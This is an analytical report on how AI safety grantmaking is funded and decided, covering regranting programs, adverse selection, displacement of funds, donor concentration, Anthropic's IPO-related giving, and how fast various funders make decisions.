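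Part-time deciders do need enough time to assess applications. Bergal (2023), who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Coefficient, described the strain on its managers in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. They generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, and applications grew from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Managers struggled to fit the work around their main jobs and discussed grants less and less. A former manager replied that the fund should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise, because its busy experts had a fair amount of power and little supervision.

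Bergal nevertheless had no particular reason to think the quality of the grants had fallen. She thought the LTFF had found good projects that other funders couldn't, because anyone could apply at any time for almost anything. Her experience is therefore better evidence that part-time grantmaking is unreliable than that it leads to poor choices.

Manifund had similar trouble with the five regrantors who held its largest budgets in 2023, up to about $400,000 each. According to Manifund's review of that year, most were too busy to look for projects, and much of their money was unspent until the last weeks of December. Three of them then recommended several grants in a rush. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared at the end of the year. In September, before the rush, the donor who supplied the money had judged the grants made by then somewhat better than expected.

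Manifund also argues that regrantors can give grantees more advice than foundation staff, who may each be responsible for hundreds of grants. But in the same review, it found that regrantors had little contact with grantees after funding them. One exception was the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 for a set of research projects, then doubled the grant two months later after seeing their progress.

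### Adverse selection

A part-time decider may not know that other funders have already turned a project down, which exposes them to adverse selection. Suppose 100 projects apply to a careful funder, and half of them deserve money. The funder supports 40 of the 50 good projects and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so only 10 of the 50 it rejects are good. A regrantor who comes across one of the rejected projects might find the proposal persuasive without realizing that its chance of being good has dropped from one in two to one in five.

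*Select examples of adverse selection* (Zhang, 2023) gives anonymized cases from the LTFF. One applicant proposed what seemed to be a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another had already received a grant and produced no results or explanation. Perhaps most often, the LTFF had funded an applicant before and found the results mediocre. In other cases, Zhang looked into rumors and found serious concerns about the applicant's integrity.

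Many of these projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it, when the LTFF had already rejected it.

Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a project, because public criticism could discourage applicants and some of the information is private. So an outsider cannot easily tell whether other funders never saw a project, rejected it for a good reason, made a mistake or had different goals.

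Stein-Perlman's remedy is to ask other funders. In the comments under Zhang's post, Manifund wrote that it had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants on only two of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. It thought checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow for small ones. The LTFF and one team at Coefficient had been sharing information for about a year, although data protection made this hard for most applications.

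Another commenter objected that private exchanges would let one person's opinion of an applicant follow them from funder to funder. This is a real problem, because a second opinion adds little if it copies the first. In one of Zhang's own examples, Zhang worried about warning signs in an applicant's history, but another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true. Regrantors could avoid most of this problem by asking other funders for facts, such as whether an earlier grant produced anything, and then making up their own minds.

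Adverse selection is also weaker when a project has not applied for money before. Rob Long was unsure whether to ask anyone for support when Becker approached him. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk in 2025 partly because he thought other funders had overlooked it, so he did not count the lack of other funding against it.

The LTFF's managers also worked part-time, so full-time work doesn't explain its advantage here. They had records of past grants and colleagues to consult, and a regranting program could provide both.

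### When any one person can say yes

When many people can each fund a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead, and that person is also the most likely to have overrated it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters most when a project could do harm, because the people who correctly said no cannot undo the grant.

The same arithmetic helps unusual projects that deserve money. Imagine a harmful project that each person has a 5% chance of mistaking for a good one, and an excellent but odd project that each person has only a 20% chance of appreciating. Thirteen regrantors, each judging independently, would produce these results:

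| Chance of funding | One person decides | Any of 13 can say yes | Majority of a five-person committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful project | 5% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Excellent, odd project | 20% | 95% | 6% |

The effect would be smaller among real regrantors, because they don't all see every project and they read each other's comments. But choosing a voting rule requires deciding whether bad grants or missed opportunities are worse. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* made this point and thought the answer was not obvious.

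Manifund considers missed opportunities the bigger problem. In reply to Zhang, it compared safety grants to early investments in startups, where missing one huge success costs more than backing many failures. Another commenter objected that a startup investor can lose only the investment, whereas a safety grant might fund outreach that alienates people or work that handles dangerous information carelessly. Manifund agreed that this risk is real but doubted that it should carry much weight. It imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all would do 600 units of good. If instead two did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all would do 1,000 units of harm, and careful screening would be essential. Manifund believes AI safety is more like the first case. It also argues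 that the best projects often look unimpressive at first. For example, Alexander's grants program backed the prediction-market company Manifold, which the startup investor Y Combinator turned down.

A student's trip to a conference can hardly do much harm, so one person's approval is enough. A test of advanced AI abilities could do more. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for a new benchmark. Richardson (2025), a Manifund employee, worried in the review *What makes a good "regrant"?* that AI companies could use such benchmarks to train more capable systems. The plans were confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether the concern applied. Richardson acknowledged that people disagree about the danger, but this is the kind of grant that most needs a second opinion. Manifund's own checks don't provide one, because they cover legality and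 fit with its mission rather than merit.

### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's main evidence that regrantors choose well is its support for Timaeus. In 2023, four regrantors gave a total of $143,000 for a six-month project on how structure develops inside AI models during training. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 of that. He had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, so he knew things about the team that most funders didn't.

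The team founded Timaeus, which merged in 2026 into Resolution, a research group trying to automate work on AI alignment. Coefficient awarded Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the regrants would be worth if donors had bought shares in Timaeus:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
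3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its whole regranting budget to date.

The 20% figure is cautious, since Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But counting the full $160 million makes the result look better, because only $108 million is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs.

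Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same proportion of itself each year, but doesn't reduce the regrantors' stake for the later sales. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of their original share.

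| Assumptions | Growth | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 times | $7.6m |
| Only the certain $108 million | 36 times | $5.2m |
| Manifund's version, with 20% dilution a year | 27 times | $3.9m |
| Half of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | 133 times | $19.1m |

So this one grant might or might not "pay back" the whole program, depending on assumptions that nobody can check, because no shares existed.

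In any case, the result would not measure impact. A large grant shows that Coefficient expects good work from Resolution, which had yet to do most of it. The method also uses a full-time grantmaker's approval as evidence that part-time deciders choose well. If foundations overlook valuable projects, as supporters of regranting believe, those projects would not count.

Manifund also picked Timaeus as an example after seeing how things turned out, from a program that has made 331 grants. Any funder with a long list of grants can find a success this way. Whoever made the first donation to MATS could do a similar calculation, since Manifund thinks that donation was worth orders of magnitude more than one made to MATS today.

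Timaeus still counts in the regrantors' favor. Its other funding in 2023 came mainly from SFF, whose evaluators also work part time. Large grants from Coefficient came only in 2025, according to Manifund. Hoogland says the regrants let his team start months earlier and probably helped persuade SFF. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have raised the later money anyway, so the regrantors mostly gave it an earlier and more secure start.

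### Other grants, good and doubtful

Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past regrants, then listed six of the top eight as its biggest successes. Five of the six show how much the regrantors' role varied:

| Project | Regrants | Earlier funding | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | None | At least four other funders supported it |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | None mentioned | He founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
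| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $38,000 | No outside funding | It grew to five full-time staff |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | None for research | It merged into Resolution |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception | $335,000 | $2 million | It grew to around 40 people |

The smallest grants give the best evidence that regrantors find things early. Neuronpedia was a plan for a game when it received its $2,500 and only later became a research tool, so the regrantors were right about its creator more than about the plan. Long received $7,200 for five weeks of his time, a year before he founded Eleos, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He called the grant "absolutely clutch." He was already a leading expert and might have founded Eleos anyway, but $7,200 is very little to pay for even a small chance of having helped.

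Apollo is the weakest example. Coefficient and SFF had already given it $2 million, so Manifund is less excited about this grant. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on the grant, again based on money that Apollo raised later.

Manifund has also written about grants it thinks were a poor fit for regranting. Besides the Epoch grant, Richardson criticized $250,000 for a publication on AI that the regrantor was advising, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group whose leaders seemed inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Each was a large grant from a very busy regrantor to an organization that already had other funders. Manifund stressed that the money might still do good. Adam Gleave, who made the SaferAI grant, defended it by saying that SaferAI couldn't take money from Coefficient.

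These three grants totaled $550,000, nearly three times the $189,000 that regrantors gave to the three projects Richardson liked best. Manifund responded by giving smaller budgets to more people in 2025.

### Do regrantors fund what others miss?

In the 2025 cycle, under the revised program, regrantors' largest commitment was $365,000 to Forethought. The money came from five regrantors and made up about 18% of the $2.0 million that all regrantors gave that cycle. Forethought was already known in the field. In comments on Manifund's grant record, Ethan Perez wrote that it had been one of the biggest influences on his own safety research, and Alexandra Bates thought it was short of money.

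Lightcone Infrastructure, AI Digest and Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers, also had track records. These three and Forethought received $712,000, about 36% of the total. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget. He said he had wanted to fund individuals researching deceptive AI, but thought Lightcone deserved support.

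Four of the other large recipients were newer or more unusual. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney. Two regrantors put $100,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Another $80,000 went to research on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating, and $70,000 went to the Asterisk fellowship. These four received about 20% of the money and better fit Manifund's advice to look for projects that large funders don't know about.

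Supporting a known organization can still be the right choice. Gavin Leech noted that several groups like Apart struggle to get money from institutions, and Apart's funding was about to run out. The names on a list of grants don't show whether regrantors are correcting large funders' mistakes about such groups or funding projects that better-informed people have sensibly declined.

Later funding from other donors doesn't settle the question either. Becker was the first donor to almost all the projects he funded in 2023, and most of them later raised significant money elsewhere. That could mean he spotted good projects early, or that they would have found funding without him. He also left some promising projects to funders who knew more about the subject, and those funders supported them all.

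### Reviews of small grants

Measuring how often small grants work requires following up on the failures too. Sempere (2021) did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for 23 LTFF grants, at least two years after the fund made them. He left out five others because of a possible conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
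| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. (The first two rows make up 40% of the money and 48% of the grants.) He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that took risks. People who had already done similar work did noticeably better, which is a reason to doubt bets on complete newcomers.

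These judgments are rough because Sempere mostly relied on quick internet searches. When he followed up on some of the grantees he could find little about, he learned that several had done work they hadn't published or had made hard to find. Even when a grant clearly succeeded, its wider effects could be uncertain. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this a success but couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

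Other part-time grantmakers have found their results just as hard to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant to a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival plan that opponents had put forward to distract voters unexpectedly passed. The city got a new voting method, and Alexander was unsure whether to count the grant as a success.

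Regranting doesn't seem to have had even a rough review of this kind. The Future Fund planned one for the autumn of 2022, but FTX collapsed that November. Manifund publishes how much each project received, but not what came of it. It says it finds its regrantors' choices hard to judge because the regrantors know more about their subjects than it does.

### What a fair comparison would need

Sempere's figures can't be compared with Coefficient's results, because Coefficient mostly makes larger grants to more established groups. A fair test would have part-time and full-time grantmakers choose from the same applications, for grants of the same size, without seeing each other's choices. grantmaking.ai's 581 applications would have been a good pool. A donor could then fund a random sample of the projects that only one group picked, since projects that both picked wouldn't help compare the two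 groups. Two years later, judges who don't know which group picked each project would have to assess the results, counting harm as well as success.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose full-time grantmakers succeed with 58% of their grants and part-timers with 48%. The judges would need about 390 grants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Manifund's regrantors had supported only 201 projects by July 2026. If most of the good comes from a few exceptional projects, success rates are a poor measure, and even 390 grants per group might be too few.

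If the grants are small, a full-time grantmaker's slightly better choices may not justify a salary. But relying on volunteers has a downside if they would otherwise spend those hours on research.

A shared pool of applications would leave out projects that regrantors find themselves, which may be the most valuable ones. To assess those, a program would need to record, at the time of each grant, which other funders had seen the project and what they decided. Manifund already asks regrantors to explain their choices publicly, so it could ask for this information too.

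## Do these channels bring in new donors?

Even a regrantor with excellent judgment may be spending money that would have gone to AI safety anyway. It helps to ask separately who supplies the money, who decides where it goes, and whether it is additional, meaning that the field would not otherwise have received it. If a longtime donor to AI safety gives budgets to 15 regrantors, 15 people decide where the money goes, but it all comes from one person and perhaps none of it is additional. If 2,000 newcomers pay into a fund with three staff, the money is new, but very few people decide where it goes.

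### How one gift displaces another

Suppose a research group needs $100,000. A foundation plans to give it $80,000, and nobody else is interested. A regrantor then gives $30,000. The group now needs only $70,000 more, so the foundation gives that amount and keeps $10,000. The group ends up with $20,000 more than it would have had without the regrantor. The other $10,000 of the regrant is displacement, which grantmakers call "funging."

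The effect on the whole field depends on where the regrantor's money came from and what the foundation does with its spare $10,000:

| Source of the $30,000 | Use of the foundation's $10,000 | Gain for the group | Gain for other AI safety projects | Gain for the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor new to AI safety | Another AI safety project | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| A donor new to AI safety | Malaria prevention | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
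| A donor who would have funded other AI safety projects | Another AI safety project | $20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |

In the last row, other projects lose the donor's $30,000 and gain the foundation's $10,000. The field has no more money than before, but $20,000 has moved to a project the regrantor prefers, which is useful if the regrantor chooses well.

A real example is from 2023, when SFF set its grants after Lightspeed Grants had set its own. SFF aimed for a total amount for each applicant, counting what Lightspeed had already decided to give (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The research group FAR AI received $473,000 from Tallinn through Lightspeed and $404,000 from him through SFF. If SFF's target was the sum of the two, it would have tried to give FAR AI about $877,000 had Lightspeed given nothing. Lightspeed's grant would then have mostly freed Tallinn's money for other applicants.

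A gift can also help a project raise money from other funders. The early regrants to Timaeus, for example, may have helped it get funding from SFF. But if SFF had a fixed amount to spend, that funding left less for other applicants.

### Two donors behind most of the money

SFF's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million in grants. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million, according to Manifund. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder, the round recommended $34.33 million. Moskovitz's money nearly doubled the size of the round and does not seem to have displaced Tallinn's giving to SFF.

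It is harder to tell whether Moskovitz's $29 million is additional, because he and Cari Tuna are also Coefficient's main donors. Coefficient expected to more than double its own giving in the same year, so it did not obviously cut back to make room for SFF. But the couple might eventually have given the $29 million through Coefficient anyway. In that case, SFF changed who chose the projects, and perhaps made the money arrive sooner, but did not increase what the field receives in the long run.

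Manifund calls this SFF's first round with more than one funder. That seems wrong, because SFF's announcement for the second half of 2023 names both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute's grants in the published list total $1.55 million. Both additional funders were therefore active in the field before they joined.

Lightcone Commons set out to attract a wider group. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list of funders for the first round:

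| Funder | Expected amount | Earlier role in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m | Main funder of SFF |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m | Main funder of Coefficient |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5m | Unknown |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m | Grantmaker since 2017 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m | Spinoff of the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 | Winner of the first donor lottery |
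| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 | Not stated |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62% of the $24.3 million, and the two existing funds for another 16%. The LTFF was closing and used the round to spend donations it already had. Tallinn had given it about $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed in late 2023, but it had probably spent that money long before the round.

The anonymous donors' $5 million is the most likely to be new money for AI safety, but they may have supported the field before. Tallinn also made his $10 million conditional on other funders providing $10 million, which gave Habryka a strong reason to recruit more donors. The others on the list, excluding Moskovitz, had offered only about $9.3 million, so the condition might not have been met without Moskovitz, who is also one of the field's largest donors.

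By November 1, Lightcone Commons expected the round to grant about $45 million, nearly twice the launch total. Its website still named the other funders but no longer mentioned the anonymous donors, and it gave amounts only for the two funds. If the anonymous donors had dropped out and the smaller funders had kept to their original amounts, Tallinn and Moskovitz would have supplied about $41 million, or 90%. But the anonymous donors may have stayed in and preferred not to be mentioned.

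Tallinn and Moskovitz probably supplied between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the $117 million that SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together expected to give in 2026. Their share would be two-thirds if they gave Lightcone Commons only what they had offered at launch, and nine-tenths if they covered all the growth in the round and replaced the anonymous donors.

SFF's matching pledges could also attract outside donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* mentions a rate of $2 for every $1 from other people. If Tallinn pledges up to $200,000 to a group at that rate, the group must raise $100,000 to collect all of it, so it has a reason to look for new supporters. If every pledge in 2025 had used this rate, the groups would have needed about $4.9 million from other donors to collect the full $9.7 million. But the $100,000 adds nothing to the field's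 total funding if the donors would otherwise have given it to another AI safety group.

### Manifund and the funders of small grants

Most of the initial money for Manifund's regranting program also came from one anonymous donor. The site as a whole has many more donors, but one fund has become important to its growth.

That fund is JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started it in 2023 to respond quickly to urgent needs. It has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made over 150 grants.

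The fund made 17 grants through its Manifund account in 2025 and 28 in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund mentions them as an example of money that may appear twice in its comparison of funders. This suggests that they are part of its own totals, although it doesn't say so outright. If they are, the totals divide like this:

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's fund | $1.75m | $2.77m |
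| Everyone else on Manifund | $4.15m | $4.28m |
| Total | $5.90m | $7.05m |

Zhang's fund would then account for 30% of the money in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If both groups keep giving at the same rate through December, the fund will account for about three-fifths of the site's growth over the year. Manifund provides the payment system for these grants, but Zhang had already raised the money and chooses the projects. The site's growth is therefore weak evidence that Manifund itself is attracting new donors.

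Zhang may be bringing in new donors. A pooled fund can reach people who have money but no time to choose projects, and some of its donors may never have supported AI safety before. Others may have moved their giving from another fund.

BlueDot Impact is a clearer example of an existing donor's money moving through a new channel. Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, about 36% of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised in total. That grant supports all of BlueDot's work, including its courses, so it is impossible to say how much went into small grants.

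In September 2026, Coefficient also handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers to work on AI safety or related problems, along with a grant to support it. Applicants to that program now apply to BlueDot instead of Coefficient. This may bring faster decisions and more grants, but at least some of the program's money still comes from the same donors.

Donor lotteries and grantmaking.ai's first round relied on established donors too.

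### A fund with many small donors

The clearest example of a broad donor base is Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and other new technologies. Longview reported that 2,171 people gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690. Longview's professional grantmakers chose six grants for the year. The recipients included groups that train people for government jobs, arrange discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and test what AI systems can do.

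This is almost the reverse of regranting, because thousands of people supplied the money and a small professional staff decided where it went. Donors did not have to study an organization's budget or find out whether someone else would fund it.

The total was small, however. About 49,000 donors giving the average amount would be needed to match what Tallinn is giving through SFF's 2026 main round. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the fund provided at most 3% of that.

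Some of the $1.5 million was probably additional, because people who give a few hundred dollars have little access to the large funders' networks. Longview's private funds, for example, are for donors giving more than $100,000. But the six recipients may have gained less than the full $1.5 million, because Longview might otherwise have persuaded a richer client to pay for one of the grants. In that case, the small donors freed the client's money for something else, and the field still gained if the client spent it on another AI safety project (see the first row of the displacement table).

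Longview is closing the fund, according to Manifund. Small donors can still contribute to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time manager, or choose projects themselves on Manifund. Longview's private funds remain open to large donors, and only contributors receive reports on them. This makes it easier to support confidential or riskier projects but gives the public less information.

Some newer large funding has come through foundations with professional staff. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund run by his own foundation, which had already supported several AI safety groups. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and hoped to give about $100 million in 2026. Some of these donors may have funded AI safety before, but the two foundations show that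 a fund can broaden the sources of funding without regrantors or a crowdfunding site.

### Anthropic's listing

The staff of AI companies could become a much larger group of new donors. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, went public in November 2026 and reached a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that its seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will also become millionaires when they sell their shares.

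Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes an arrangement for early employees in which the company gave three shares for every one donated, so a $10,000 gift of stock sent $40,000 to charity. About half of the staff take part in the program. The company's contribution is probably the money that most clearly adds to total charitable giving, because employees cannot spend it on themselves. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) points out that other shareholders bear part of the cost of Anthropic's charitable commitments.

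The company also announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October, separate from the founders' pledges and the staff program. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic. If shareholders approve, it will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board can add 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by another 50% above a set baseline.

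According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will serve the public good when all three commitments are combined. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that would be about $300 billion:

| Source | Approximate value | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | Each founder |
| Staff gifts and company matching | $113bn | Each employee |
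| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75bn | The company |

The staff figure is what remains after subtracting the other two from $300 billion, so it could be wrong by tens of billions. All three amounts also change with the share price.

The Public Benefit Fund may give little to independent AI safety groups. Anthropic's main example of what it could support is helping workers who lose out because of AI, and the company says it keeps its own safety research inside the business. If the fund did support outside groups, Anthropic would choose them. This concern is weaker for donations from employees, who choose for themselves and may disagree with the company.

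### How much could reach AI safety

According to Pollard, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended charitable giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the extra $1.85 billion a year could double the field's funding, since the total expected for 2026 in Manifund's table of major funders is about the same.

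Many employees have other priorities. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes they will help people in extreme poverty, and animal charities are preparing for larger donations. Some employees also give to politicians. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted $401,250 in staff donations to the campaigns of four American politicians by March 2026. (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

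The money may also arrive slowly. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and have too many options. Pledges such as Giving What We Can's are not legally binding, and a fall in the share price would reduce their value.

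Other donors can change their giving before new money arrives because they expect it. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new diseases, argued that a donation is worth more now if charities will soon have plenty of money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. So existing funders could give more at first because they expect others to take over later, then cut back once staff donations arrive.

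### Who is courting the new donors

Several funders would like to help employees choose. Coefficient announced a new head of its donor advisory work in October 2026, who will expand its services for major philanthropists. The main options differ in how much power they leave with the donor:

| Organization | Donors it seeks | Who usually chooses projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $250,000 a year | Its staff |
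| Longview private funds | Over $100,000 | Its staff |
| Lightcone Commons | At least $100,000 a year | The donor, or evaluators the donor trusts |
| Manifund regranting | At least $50,000 a year | Regrantors, or donors who fund their own budgets |

Transformer also named Astralis as a likely beneficiary. However, Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund.

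If employees give through Coefficient, AI safety will have more donors but the same people will make most of the decisions. In October 2025, Coefficient published a post urging other funders to correct its blind spots, which they cannot do if they just follow its advice. Regranting and shared rounds can instead spread decisions among more people as the money grows. Manifund also suits employees who want to support independent researchers from a donor-advised fund.

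These advantages depend on which evaluators the donors trust. If most employees choose the same few, Lightcone Commons could concentrate decisions almost as much as a foundation does.

### Are lab employees independent donors?

Donations from employees of AI companies would make the field less dependent on Tallinn and Moskovitz, and these employees also understand the technology. Leif Wenar, a philosopher who has criticized effective altruism, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if they used their money to improve their own industry, where they are experts. Manifund already relies on this expertise, since some of its regrantors have come from Anthropic.

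The objection is that these donors also gain when their employer does well. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay posted after Transformer's article, compares Anthropic staff to a drug company that funds the institute testing its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, an institute that needs the company's money is less able to report bad results. Similarly, a safety group that depends on donations from Anthropic's employees might hesitate to call for limits on Anthropic.

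Anthropic employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest in the company, so even without pressure they may favor work that helps it make safer products over advocacy for it to stop. Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development would then grow more slowly, even if each donor acted sincerely.

According to the essay, employees may not act as a bloc. Employees of drug companies often donate to critics of their industry, and some Anthropic employees may do the same. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, are also funding AI safety and policy. The concern is strongest if employees agree with each other and other funders don't keep up.

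AI safety already has financial ties to Anthropic, apart from any donations by its staff. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reported that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, by default give the shares from newer investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This keeps their AI policy grants separate from any profit.

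SFF's grants show why a mix of donors matters. Its published list for the second half of 2023 included $20,000 for PauseAI, $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement" and $30,000 for another project seeking a moratorium, all from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Whether or not she is right, Tallinn's support made such campaigns less dependent on one funder's approval. New donors could do the same for other groups, but only if some of them will fund critics of their employer.

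The risk also varies with the work. A donation from an Anthropic employee creates little difficulty for a project that teaches basic AI safety, but more for a group that tests Anthropic's models. Some groups have responded by limiting which donations they accept. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policies on donations from AI companies' staff.

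The essay predicts that, if the concern is justified, Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. It gives no figure for current funding, but Manifund's $1.85 billion can serve as a rough one. If other sources stayed at that level, Anthropic's founders and staff would need to give about $1.23 billion a year to reach 40%. That is 1.1% of the founders' $112 billion pledge, so the threshold is quite reachable.

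Crossing it would show dependence without proving that donors had influenced anyone's findings. The essay also predicts that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field, which would be a better sign of influence. Even then, someone would need to check whether those groups had applied for money and how strong their proposals were.

### Data that would settle the question

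Public grant records do not show where a funder's own money came from. Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026, tracks $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. It can show that two funders supported the same project. But the individual grants it lists for Zhang's fund account for only 9% of an estimated $47 million, and even a complete list would not identify the fund's donors.

A useful dataset would track donors for several years, with names removed, and record how much each gave to AI safety through every fund and platform, what they gave to other causes, and when they first joined each channel. Platforms would need to use a shared code for each donor, so that someone who appeared on both SFF and Lightcone Commons was counted once. They could also ask donors, before each gift, what they would otherwise do with the money.

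Even these records would need careful reading. Suppose an engineer gives $50,000 to AI safety in 2026 and $220,000 in 2027, $200,000 of it through Manifund. Manifund handled $200,000, but the engineer's total giving rose by only $170,000. And if 2027 is the first year the engineer can sell most of their shares, much of that increase would have happened without Manifund.

It would be best to compare employees who became able to sell at the same time. A platform could invite a random half of interested donors in the spring of 2027 and the rest six months later, then compare how much each group gave to AI safety in the meantime. Six months might be too short, since some of the second group would wait for their turn, so the platform should track both groups for at least another year.

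## How fast the money moves, and what speed costs

Supporters of these channels also promise fast funding. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months, but cites no source. Most AI safety funders aim to be quicker, and a few answer within a week.

### Decision times compared

The table separates what funders promise from what they have measured or what public dates show. Most of the figures come from Manifund's November comparison of funders.

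| Channel | Promised time to a decision | Actual time to a decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 working days | 5 days on average | After a claim and any checks |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | not listed | 12 days on average | not listed |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | not listed | not listed |
| Manifund regranting | Under a week at best, once a regrantor recommends the grant | not listed | not listed |
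| Falcon Fund | About a week | not listed | not listed |
| SFF speculation grants | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| grantmaking.ai | 15 days after the priority deadline | not listed | Under way 3 to 4 weeks after that deadline |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days for a first reply | not listed | not listed |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | not listed | Median of 29 days | not listed |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks | not listed | not listed |
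| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | 14 days for quick grants, otherwise early August | Most rejections on time, grants late | Over 2 months for one quick grant |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months after the deadline | 10 weeks or less for one grant | Promised within another month |
| Coefficient Giving's open calls | Within 3 months | not listed | Median of 22 days for American nonprofits and individuals in 2024 |
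| SFF main round, 2026 | September | 161 days after the deadline | not listed |

The LTFF's 29-day median comes from *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). If the median includes quick rejections, successful applicants probably waited longer.

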